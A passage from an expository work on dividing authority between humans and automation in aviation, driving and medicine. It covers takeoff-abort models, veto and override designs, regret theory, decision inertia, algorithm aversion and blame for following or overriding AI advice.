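A pilot who is never late loses half as much as the machine. But the machine does better once s exceeds 1/36, or about 2.8%, so a pilot who is on time for 97 of every 100 correct aborts does slightly worse than a machine with no judgement. For simplicity, the example ignores the extra loss when one of her needless aborts is also late.

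The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the alerts are.

| Share of alerts that are true | Machine's average loss | Pilot's average loss | The machine does better if the share of late aborts exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 + 22.5s | 17.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 1 + 36s | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 + 40.5s | 0% |

If half the alerts are false, the pilot's judgement makes up for a good deal of lateness. If only 10% are false, the machine makes no more wrong decisions than she does, so it is the better choice if she is ever late.

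A moment later, neither the pilot nor the machine can stop the aircraft in time. A machine that still aborted would lose 50 on every alert. One that continued would lose 8 on average, because the engine has failed in 80% of cases and taking off with a failed engine loses 10. A pilot who aborted in 5% of cases, wrongly believing she could still stop, would lose an average of 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 8 = 10.1. Judging correctly whether the engine has failed can no longer reduce the loss, so Inagaki's machine always continues.

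### Takeoffs in the simulator

In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested changing the message shown after an engine failure. "Go" or "Abort" worked better than the conventional "Engine failure". But such advice can quickly go out of date, a problem they called time-fragility. "Abort" may be right when it appears and disastrous a second later. They thought time-fragility might affect people's trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves, and they proposed a display to make it visible.

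A companion experiment, also from 1999, varied both the message and who had authority in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. Inagaki (2005) describes the two arrangements of authority in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*. In one, the person made every decision, while in the other, the computer could take control and continue the takeoff if it determined that the person could no longer begin to stop by V1. The clearer messages helped, but some aircraft still ran off the runway when people had full authority, whereas none did when the computer could take over.

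The absence of overruns is limited evidence for shared authority, because a computer that takes over only to continue a takeoff cannot cause one. It could still have continued a takeoff that it should have left to the pilot. Inagaki's 2003 chapter on adaptive automation partly addresses this concern by reporting that shared authority also led to more accurate decisions than better messages alone. Neither account gives the number of participants or overruns, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

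Hua and colleagues' 2025 face-matching experiment also suggests that clear advice is not always enough. But the system in that experiment could not act by itself, so the result is not evidence about whether the computer should have been able to take over.

In a 1997 experiment by Inagaki, Moray and Itoh, thirty students ran a simulated heating plant whose pipes sometimes leaked or broke. The computer's warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. Far more accidents happened when the computer could only advise than when it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. But for small faults, the students managed the plant more efficiently, especially when the warnings were reliable. Inagaki concluded that people should stay in control to avoid needless shutdowns.

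People may not want a machine to take over, even if it would help them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) did not take acceptance for granted, so in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* they studied how far people trusted a machine that could take authority when time was short. A pilot who expects to fight the machine for the controls might be worse off than one with no automated help.

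### Approval, veto, override and fixed limits

Designers can divide authority in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the pilots do nothing and when they disagree with the machine. The table applies four designs to the ridge example.

| Design | If neither pilot does anything | If the captain insists on continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine asks for approval | The aircraft continues | The aircraft continues |
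| The machine allows a limited time to veto | The aircraft climbs when the time runs out | The aircraft continues if she vetoes in time |
| The machine acts, but the pilots can override it | The aircraft climbs | The aircraft continues if she overrides it |
| The machine enforces a fixed limit | The aircraft stays within the limit | The aircraft stays within the limit |

Requiring the crew to approve the machine's actions protects them from its errors if they recognise those errors, but doesn't help if they are unconscious or confused. Aegis, a US Navy ship-defence system, has a mode that requires approval, in which the weapon process is automatic but an operator must press the fire button. According to Inagaki, it also has a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the operator too little time to respond.

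A veto reverses the default, so silence counts as consent. This suits an emergency climb but can be wrong in other situations. Inagaki imagines a car that has been steering itself and detects that the driver has stopped helping. It announces that it will hand back control in a few seconds. If the driver is drowsy and says nothing, the car returns the steering to someone who is unfit to drive.

Whether there is time for a veto depends on how early the warning comes. Modern ground-proximity systems warn of a collision 20 to 30 seconds ahead, so designers could perhaps allow five seconds for a veto and still leave time to climb. On the runway, pilots have one or two seconds for the whole decision, and a veto would use all of that time. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact.

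The veto must also last long enough for a person to use it. Suppose a pilot needs two seconds to notice a message, four to judge whether it is right and one to press a button. A five-second window gives her no real veto, because she would have to press the button before she had finished judging the message.

Even a usable veto takes the operator's attention. In a 2001 computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power station, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki found that the work finished soonest, on average, when the machine allowed a limited time for a veto, but the operator's workload was lowest when the machine acted first and reported afterwards. The operators were also simulated, so these results depend on how well the software represented real ones.

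A machine can also announce an action as it begins, without allowing a veto. Inagaki and his colleagues placed this at "level 6.5" on Sheridan's scale, between a limited veto and acting before informing anyone. The announcement may keep the operator from being surprised and working against the action. Inagaki and Furukawa compared such designs for cars in a 2004 simulation and found significantly more accidents when the car only told the driver to brake than when it braked by itself, either at once or after waiting for the driver to respond.

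The ground-collision avoidance system on some US fighters sounds a "pull up" warning before it acts. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre. The pilot can also override the computer. The system does not need the pilot's approval to act, which is especially valuable when the pilot has fainted under high acceleration.

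Fighters can climb steeply, so the computer can wait before taking over until a pilot who had seen the ground would almost certainly have pulled up. An airliner needs more time and space to climb away, so a similar system would have to act earlier, when the crew might still have good reasons to disagree. It would therefore probably make more unnecessary interventions.

An override is useful only if the crew understand what they are overriding and have time to act. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots could counter it, but it started again. They also had switches to disable it, but too little time and information to use them well as they tried to work out what was happening while other warnings sounded. Both aircraft crashed,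 killing 346 people.

Fixed limits avoid a struggle over control by ruling out certain actions in advance. On most modern Airbus aircraft, the flight computers normally prevent the pilot from banking too steeply, stalling or overstressing the aircraft. A pilot who sees a ridge ahead can pull the control fully back and rely on the computer to keep the climb as steep as is safe. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners have similar protections, but the pilot can generally override them by pulling or pushing harder.

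The argument for Boeing's approach is that a pilot may need to risk breaking the aircraft in an emergency. In 1985, the captain of a 747 that dived near San Francisco recovered by pulling about 5 g, roughly twice the load the designers had allowed for in normal use. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed. A fixed limit on load might have prevented that recovery, though a computer able to enforce the limit might also have prevented the dive.

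The captain above the ridge has decided to continue, so under the first three designs she would refuse, veto or override the climb. Designers could instead require both pilots to agree before cancelling the climb. The first officer would then only have to withhold his agreement, which should be easier than taking the controls from his captain. This rule would not help if the first officer gave in, and it could delay a justified override. Inagaki's model has only one pilot, so it does not cover who in a crew should hold the veto.

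### Responsibility without time to act

Many designers of aircraft systems follow the principle of human-centred automation, which Charles Billings and David Woods helped to establish. It holds that a person must have final authority over the machine. The usual argument is that the captain is responsible for the safety of the flight and nobody should be responsible for what they cannot control, so the captain must be able to overrule the machine. The machine may also be wrong because of faulty equipment, software or data, and perhaps only a person can recognise a situation that its designers did not foresee.

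William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, replied in 1988 that people need a machine's help most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. A pilot with time to instruct and supervise the aid could probably do the work herself. Early experiments give each side some support. In 1991, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed one of several tasks more efficiently when they could choose whether to hand another to the automation. A 1993 study found that tired people were less likely to use the automation when they should have. In 1994, Harris and colleagues found that having this choice might be less helpful when workload could change suddenly.

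Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether the principle of giving humans the final say is correct depends on the context. The strongest argument against applying it everywhere is that people sometimes have no time to use their veto. A pilot with half a second to stop a machine has formal authority, but she cannot weigh the decision. If investigators later blame her for letting the machine act, the principle causes the unfairness it is meant to prevent.

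The argument from responsibility shows only that authority and responsibility should go together. One way to do this is to give the captain control of everything. Another is to hold the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator responsible, instead of the captain, for actions she had no time to judge. She could still exercise some authority, for example by deciding before takeoff whether the machine may intervene. The second arrangement is fairer when only seconds remain, but it works only if those organisations accept responsibility after an accident.

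The case for letting the machine take over is stronger in cars than in airliners. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) discusses why a car may need to take authority from a driver who has misread the situation. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, whereas a driver may have only a vague idea of what the car's systems do. But this lack of training also makes a driver more likely to be surprised when the car takes over.

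### What people stop noticing

A person who keeps the final say may become less able to use it. In a 2003 experiment, Inagaki had 20 students supervise a car that controlled its own distance from the vehicle ahead. The car could brake only gently, so the students had to take over if that vehicle slowed sharply. For seven trials in a row, an alert correctly signalled when to take over. On the next trial the alert failed, and the students were significantly slower to respond. They were in charge throughout but had come to wait for the alert before acting.

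*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) reports an experiment with automated pilots for surveillance missions. An automated pilot that avoided collisions was more consistent. But when operators were busy, only 44.4% correctly answered a question about the current situation, compared with 70.3% when the automated pilot followed a set route. The experimenters wanted people to be able to override the machine, and proposed an adaptive version to keep operators engaged.

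Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) still treat this loss of awareness as a well-documented problem in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. Because people can lose awareness, designers cannot judge an override only by whether a fully informed person would use it correctly. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) therefore makes the effects on human performance a primary test of how far to automate.

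### Current guidance in aviation

In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows people and AI to share authority but expects human oversight. Veyrié and colleagues use the second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, as their framework. On EASA's own scale, "Level 2" covers AI systems that cooperate or collaborate with people under human oversight. At Level 2B, the more advanced form, the person and the system can change who does what as they work, while keeping a shared picture of the situation. EASA also asks developers to document how they divide the tasks and to give users timely explanations they can understand.

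Veyrié and colleagues worked with expert air traffic controllers to design an assistant called CODA. It has three modes:

- In the manual mode, it monitors the situation and informs the controller.
- In the second mode, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm.
- In the most active mode, it starts the action and tells the controller, who can veto it.

Even in its most active mode, CODA handles only non-critical tasks. The controller remains solely responsible for separating aircraft and resolving conflicts between them, and can interrupt or reverse the assistant's actions. The 2026 paper describes the design and the controllers' requirements but does not measure whether CODA makes traffic safer or more efficient.

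This agrees with the advice of a US National Research Council committee in the late 1990s, which wanted information gathering and analysis to be highly automated but thought that controllers should make most decisions. The committee's advice seems to conflict with Inagaki, who would give the machine authority over one of the most dangerous decisions in flying. The two cases differ mostly in how much time the person has. A controller who notices two aircraft converging several minutes ahead has time to question the machine's suggestion, while a pilot at V1 does not. It is therefore sensible to keep machines away from critical decisions when people have time to make them, but not when only a second remains.

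Aviation already makes an exception for collision avoidance, where a resolution advisory overrides the controller's instructions. Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, but Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies it for them unless they disconnect it.

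## How regret and postponement affect later decisions

A captain who overrides a terrain warning may soon wish she had obeyed it. If she climbs and the warning turns out to be false, she may wish she had carried on, though probably less strongly. Anticipating these regrets can influence her choice, and her memory of the result can influence how she responds to the next warning.

### Regret before and after a choice

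Anticipated regret is the regret that people expect to feel if a choice turns out badly, and it can change that choice. Felt regret comes afterwards, so it can only change later choices. It can also differ from what the person expected. A junior doctor may keep quiet because she dreads being wrong in front of a consultant, and then, when the patient gets worse, regret her silence far more than she would have minded the embarrassment.

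Regret also differs from disappointment. In *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues link regret to a decision that looks wrong in retrospect and disappointment to an outcome that falls short of expectations. A crew who fly around a storm and still meet rough air may be disappointed without regretting the detour.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether people feel less regret when somebody or something else made the choice. In experiments, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan (1997) found no difference in measured regret between outcomes people reached through their own decisions and outcomes a computer assigned. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, ran two more experiments and attributed the null result to how the earlier team had measured regret. If they are right, leaving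 a decision to a machine may spare people some regret. But the computer in these experiments only assigned an outcome. It gave no advice that people could question, and no crew had to respond to it within seconds.

No study seems to have measured regret in a working team of people and automated systems. Operators certainly feel regret, and *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* (Power and Alison, 2017) cites a 2014 study that linked tiredness with greater regret over clinical decisions. But most of the evidence on regret below comes from studies of students, consumers and members of the public, so applying it to pilots or doctors takes some guesswork.

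### The rule of regret theory

Economists have turned anticipated regret into a rule for choosing. Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, proposed that people value an outcome partly by comparing it with what they would have had if they had chosen differently. Suppose that in each possible situation, action A leads to an outcome worth *a*, action B leads to one worth *b*, and the situation has probability *p*. The rule is to prefer A to B if

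Σ p × Q(a − b) > 0

where Σ means adding up over all the situations. Q converts each difference into the weight it carries in the decision. It treats gains and losses alike, so that Q(−x) = −Q(x), but it gives large differences more than their proportional share. If Q left every difference unchanged, the rule would reduce to comparing average values.

Q combines the difference between the outcomes, d, with the regret or satisfaction, R, that comes from knowing what the other choice would have brought, so Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d). The last term subtracts the regret or satisfaction that choosing B would have produced.

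For an invented example, take a captain deciding whether to land from a poor approach or go around. Landing gains 1 unit of saved time and fuel with probability 0.98 and loses 40 with probability 0.02, both compared with going around. The average favours landing:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = +0.18

Now let Q raise each difference to the power 1.5 and keep its sign. The gain of 1 stays at 1, but the loss of 40 becomes about 253:

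0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 253 ≈ −4.1

The captain goes around, although nothing about the runway or the weather has changed. Based on average outcomes alone, she should land if the chance of the bad outcome is below about 2.4%, but including regret lowers that threshold to about 0.4%.

Regret theory does not predict that crews will usually go around, and few crews on unstable approaches do. A captain who puts the chance of the bad outcome at one in 1,000 would get 0.999 − 0.253, or about +0.75, so she would land even with regret fully counted. Her estimate of the danger matters at least as much as her fear of being wrong, and a career of uneventful landings will have lowered that estimate.

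The rule also has an odd consequence. Suppose a crew must divert to one of three airports, and the wind is equally likely to blow in any of three directions. The numbers measure how well each diversion would go.

| | Wind 1 | Wind 2 | Wind 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Airport B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Airport C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Airport A is worse than B by 1 in two winds and better by 2 in the third. With the same Q, the advantage counts for 2.8 and the two disadvantages together count for 2, so the crew prefer A. By the same arithmetic, they prefer B to C and C to A, so their preferences are circular.

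Critics regard this as irrational, since it seems that someone could charge such a person a small fee for each swap, forever. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, reply that under a generalised version of the theory, which covers choices among more than two actions, the person would not swap endlessly or be drained of money. Even so, a crew comparing airports two at a time could waste scarce time, and a procedure for naming the diversion airport before departure would spare them the comparison.

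### Putting off the decision

A person who expects to regret every option may put off choosing. Anderson's *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), a review of research from several disciplines, groups the ways of avoiding a decision under four headings:

- **Choice deferral** is postponing the choice. A controller waits for another sweep of the radar before moving either aircraft.
- **Status quo bias** is a preference for leaving things as they are. A crew keep the planned runway after the wind has changed.
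- **Omission bias** is a preference for harm that comes from not acting over harm that comes from acting. A doctor withholds a risky drug from a patient who is more likely to die without it.
- **Inaction inertia** is passing up a chance because one has already missed a better one.

Anderson explains all four with a model that combines reasoning and emotion. People weigh costs and benefits, but anticipated regret and the difficulty of choosing also push them towards doing nothing. The examples above are invented, and any of the decisions in them could be right. For instance, the controller's next radar sweep may settle the question.

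Psychologists who study the emergency services think that their commanders suffer from decision inertia, which differs slightly from avoiding a decision. *Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) defines the term as continued, effortful deliberation when there is little or no chance of learning anything new. Both look like delay from the outside, but someone who avoids a decision puts it off, while a commander in a state of inertia is still working hard on it.

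The study covered 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies during a two-day exercise. In the scenario, two aeroplanes had collided over a city, one falling on a residential tower and the other on a power station. Each agency's support staff sat in a separate room, the senior commanders shared another, and they communicated through logged messages. On average, an agency sent about 56 messages seeking information, 30 about decisions and 16 about actions. It also sent about twice as many messages about its own organisation as about others.

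Five outside experts then picked out six issues that agencies needed to settle together. Alison and colleagues expected three things to hinder the agencies: no deadline, more than two agencies being involved, and no clear direction from the senior commanders.

| Issue | Had a deadline | More than two agencies | Clear direction | Share of messages between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating resources | No | Yes | No | 19% |
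| Sorting casualties | No | Yes | No | 42% |
| Failure of radio channels | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Siting a reception centre | No | No | Yes | 59% |
| Evacuating people from smoke | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| Handing over to the local authority | No | No | Yes | 78% |

The two issues with all three obstacles were the only ones on which agencies talked mostly about themselves. Alison and colleagues conclude that these obstacles led teams to seek redundant information and delay action. They acknowledge that they cannot show causation and that the correlation between the number of obstacles and the messages between agencies was not significant, which is unsurprising with six issues.

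The table supports the point about deadlines less well than the other two. Two of the four issues without a deadline went smoothly, including the one with the best cooperation. Direction from above may have made the difference, but every issue that lacked it also involved more than two agencies, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of direction from that of the number of agencies. The researchers also counted messages rather than measuring time. Talk within a room went unrecorded, and some participants may have treated the message system as a place to ask questions.

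Power and Alison's interviews are more directly relevant to regret. The researchers asked 31 police, fire and ambulance commanders in north-west England, each with at least 15 years' service, to describe a difficult decision with serious consequences. The commanders worried about sending their people into danger and about what would happen to the public if they held back. This dilemma could take the form "What if I deploy now? What if I don't?" They also thought about later consequences for themselves, their teams and their organisations.

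This inertia differs from omission bias. Power and Alison suggest that a commander's duty to act makes inaction feel as blameworthy as action, and might even lead some people to act too readily. The commanders said that their experience and sense of responsibility helped them stop deliberating. They chose which events to recall, and the researchers deliberately did not count how often each theme came up, so the study does not show how common inertia is.

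Commanders worked around colleagues they distrusted. Decisions were harder when they were unsure whether to trust a colleague, or when they disagreed with one they trusted a great deal. A first officer who thinks highly of his captain may therefore deliberate longer over her call of "Continue" than one who thinks she is careless.

Commanders' goals may also affect how quickly they make decisions. *Offence or Defence?* (Power and Alison, 2017) describes a simulated terrorist shooting at a railway station in which 50 commanders worked in 13 teams. Teams that mostly aimed to achieve a good outcome, such as treating patients, logged decisions faster early in the incident, while teams that mostly aimed to prevent harm, for example to their own responders, were faster later. The result is tentative because there were only 13 teams, and decisions that were logged faster were not necessarily better.

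### When waiting is useful

Waiting is worthwhile if it may bring information that would change the decision and the crew can still act when it arrives. Power and Alison's *Decision inertia in critical incidents* (2019) describes unproductive waiting as a loop in which the decision-maker assesses the situation, thinks of options, evaluates them and starts again, without gaining useful information, until the opportunity has gone.

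In an invented example, smoke that may be toxic is drifting towards a housing estate, and the commander puts the chance that it is toxic at 30%. A needless evacuation does 10 units of harm, through falls and traffic accidents, while leaving people in toxic smoke does 100. The expected harm is therefore 0.7 × 10 = 7 units from evacuating now and 0.3 × 100 = 30 units from staying put.

A laboratory can determine with certainty in ten minutes whether the smoke is toxic. Waiting for the result does no harm if the smoke is harmless, but the late evacuation causes 15 units of harm if it is toxic. With a 0.3 probability that the smoke is toxic, the expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is less than the 7 expected from evacuating now. But if the result will take 20 minutes and the harm from delay grows to 40, the expected harm from waiting is 12, and the commander should evacuate now.

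Suppose instead that no result is coming, and the commander thinks for ten minutes before evacuating anyway. The loss is 4.5 for the delay plus 7 for the possibility that the evacuation was needless, or 11.5 in total. Those ten minutes only add to the loss, although they may feel like the same careful work as waiting for the laboratory.

Real delays are harder to classify. *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (University of Liverpool, 2019) gives the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, as an example of the harm such delays can do. Those in charge were slow to change their instructions and tell residents to leave, but the article says they were also slow to realise that the fire was out of control. People who have not yet recognised that a plan is failing need better information, whereas people stuck between two bad options need a deadline or somebody to tell them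 what matters most.

Flight crews often have too little time for this sort of inertia to develop. It is a greater danger for a crew with an hour's fuel and a minor fault, like the United crew near Portland. Power and Alison note that both too much and too little time pressure seem to make decisions worse, and call for research into how much is best. A crew without a deadline can set one, for instance by agreeing to turn for the runway when the fuel falls to a specified level.

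### How a missed chance affects the next one

Putting off a decision can make it harder to act later. Tykocinski, Pittman and Tuttle showed this in 1995 with questions about everyday purchases. In one, people imagined that they had missed the chance to buy a $100 ski pass for $40 but could still get it for $90. They were unlikely to take the offer, although it saved them $10. People who had missed only a slightly better price were more willing to buy at $90.

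Anticipated regret is one explanation for why people who missed a $40 price may refuse to pay $90. Buying at $90 would remind them of the $40 they could have paid, so they avoid the purchase. In *The Consequences of Doing Nothing*, Tykocinski and Pittman tested this by making the reminder unavoidable, and people became less reluctant to accept the second offer, since refusing it would no longer spare them the reminder. The other explanation is that $90 looks expensive after $40. *Inaction inertia*, a review by van Putten, Zeelenberg and colleagues, concludes that both contribute.

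The effect has replicated only in part. Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Inaction Inertia Effect*, repeated the study with 436 Brazilian adults. They replaced the ski resort with a farm hotel and added a scenario about a streaming service. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the second offer.

| Offer | Had missed a much better one | Had missed a slightly better one | Had missed nothing |
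|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 5.6 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Car | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Frequent-flyer scheme | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Fitness centre | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Streaming service | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

Half of the 12 comparisons in the original four scenarios matched the 1995 results. Borborema and colleagues take this as evidence for the effect, and their results agree more closely with a 2021 replication by Chen and colleagues, which had 1,555 participants. But if missing a good chance puts people off acting, people who missed a much better offer should be less willing to act than people who missed none. That difference was significant only for the car and the streaming service, and it was significant in the opposite direction for the fitness centre. In the hotel scenario, the gap between people who missed a much better price and those who missed a slightly better one arose mostly because the latter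 were keener than people who hadn't missed one at all. The size of the missed chance clearly matters, but it is much less clear that missing one reliably causes inaction.

Something similar could happen in a cockpit. A crew decide to fly past an airport with good weather and later find their destination closed. The next suitable airport is further away and has a shorter runway. Landing there is still sensible, but it would confirm that they should have stopped earlier. A nurse who didn't question a dose at the easiest moment may likewise find it harder to do so later, because somebody will ask why she didn't mention it before. Both cases are guesses, since the experiments asked people to imagine shopping and none tested operators. Plan-continuation error looks much the same to an observer and may occur without regret.

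A bad outcome can push people toward action. Earlier research had found that people expect more regret from an action that turns out badly than from inaction that turns out just as badly. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, pointed out that this research dealt with decisions in isolation. In four experiments, they varied what had happened beforehand. People attributed more regret to action when the earlier outcome was good or not mentioned, but more to inaction when it was bad. For example, a football coach who changes nothing after a defeat will have more to regret if the team loses again than a coach who changed the team.

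The 1995 and 2002 results concern different situations, which may explain why inaction led to more inaction in one and failure led to action in the other. The shoppers had missed a bargain but suffered no harm, and the new offer was a poorer version of the old one. The coach's team had been beaten. If so, a nurse who kept quiet and then saw the patient harmed would be more willing to speak up on the next shift, while one who kept quiet and saw no harm follow would not.

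The finding about coaches also suggests a reason for the captain's "Continue". She has flown on through this warning before and landed safely, so continuing feels normal and climbing feels like a departure she would have to explain. I am extending the finding from coaches to captains, whose legal duties could easily outweigh this effect.

### Trust after a machine's mistake

Seeing a machine fail can also make people less likely to rely on it next time. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The forecasts covered outcomes such as how well business students would do or how many air passengers each US state would have. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they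 had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

Avoiding a machine after one mistake can be sensible for someone who knows little about it. Suppose an operator who is right 80% of the time gets a new aid. She thinks it is equally likely to be a good one that is right 95% of the time or a poor one that is right 70% of the time. Her best estimate of its accuracy is 82.5%, so she should follow it. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is a poor one rises to 86% and her estimate falls to about 74%, so she should now prefer her own judgement. This reasoning does not justify the choice of the people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster and still bet on the human.

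Later experiments suggest that people lose trust in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, rather than disliking machines in general. Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. They relied less on the algorithm only once they had become familiar with advisers that made mistakes, and this difference disappeared if the adviser visibly learned. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, but their participants had generally not recently seen the algorithm fail.

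Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may be one reason pilots value an override they almost never use.

Nearly all of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they had time to think. Logg and colleagues also included national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues also found that people make too little use of an accurate system, though probably because they are confident in their own answers. Frequent false alarms give operators a more familiar reason to doubt a system.

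### What an operator who defers never learns

A person who follows a machine's advice usually learns the outcome, but rarely what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a doctor gives a treatment to 100 patients because a diagnostic system recommends it, and 90 recover. If 85 would have recovered without it, the advice made a difference to five, but the doctor sees 90 successes. If she wanted to withhold the treatment from some of them, she will never learn whether she was right.

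A person who defers to the system does not find out how her own choice would have turned out. This makes it harder for her to judge when to overrule the system, because she needs to know how often each of them is right when they disagree. It also protects her from regret, which depends on a comparison with the other choice. Somebody who dislikes regret therefore has a motive to defer that is unrelated to the system's accuracy.

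Overriding an automated warning doesn't always give people better information about whether it was correct. A captain who ignores a terrain warning finds out very quickly, but a radiologist who dismisses an alert and sends the patient home may hear nothing more, whether the patient stays well or goes to another hospital.

Algorithm aversion can perpetuate itself. An operator who stops consulting an aid after it makes a mistake no longer sees its correct answers, so nothing corrects her low opinion of it.

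Organisations can sometimes show people how the other choice would have turned out. If people record their own answer before seeing the machine's, a reviewer can later check the disagreements and tell them which answer was right. This works for X-rays and passport checks, where the correct answer sometimes becomes known. For a takeoff, a simulator can replay the same failure with the other choice.

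### Blame for overriding and for following

Operators may also expect other people to judge them. If a patient is harmed, a doctor who overrode a machine's correct advice clearly has to explain her decision, but one who followed wrong advice may be criticized for not using her own judgment.

Most experiments find that following a computer aid's advice reduces blame for a bad outcome. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) had medical students and other undergraduates read about doctors whose decisions had turned out badly. Readers assigned less fault to a doctor who had agreed with a computer aid, or had followed it against his own opinion, than to one who had used no aid. They blamed a doctor who had defied the aid about as much as one who had used none.

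The content of the advice matters too. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four accounts of a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended standard care, the doctor was better off having accepted the advice than having rejected it. If the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting that advice in favour of standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. This result gives little support to lawyers' worry that juries would punish doctors for following unusual advice from a machine.

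*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) also found that people are more likely to be held liable when they override a correct machine. Members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if it had also missed it, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in both versions.

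Colleagues may judge a doctor's use of AI differently than jurors do. *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 276 practising clinicians rated an imaginary doctor's skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.9 for a doctor who used no AI, 5.0 for one who used it to check a decision, and 3.8 for one who relied on it as the main tool. No patient was harmed in the scenarios compared, so the ratings measure perceived competence rather than blame. Still, a doctor could reasonably conclude that relying on AI will make her colleagues respect her less and that ignoring it may get her sued.

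Only Yang's participants were practising clinicians, and everyone in these studies was judging somebody else on paper, so the studies don't show how far expected blame changes what doctors do. In Rosbach and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight, but they might give them more if a court were going to compare their estimates with the AI's. *Offence or Defence?* cites a simulated investigation in which police officers were worse at telling relevant from irrelevant information when they worried about being held to account. Yet the pilots in the false-fire experiment who felt accountable were more likely to check. Feeling responsible for a decision may have different effects from fearing punishment for it.

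Expected blame can lead a doctor to act against the patient's interest. Suppose an alert has a 2% chance of being right, missing a real problem does 30 units of harm, and a needless test does 1. Ignoring the alert does 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 units of harm on average, while testing does 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the doctor should ignore it. If she also expects blame worth 25 units for missing a problem the machine had flagged, the total for ignoring it rises to 0.02 × (30 + 25) = 1.1, and she orders the test. She will do the same for every such alert, and nobody will blame her for the 49 tests in every 50 that are needless. If the hospital wanted her to use her judgement, it would have to review the alerts she rightly ignored as well as the one she got wrong.
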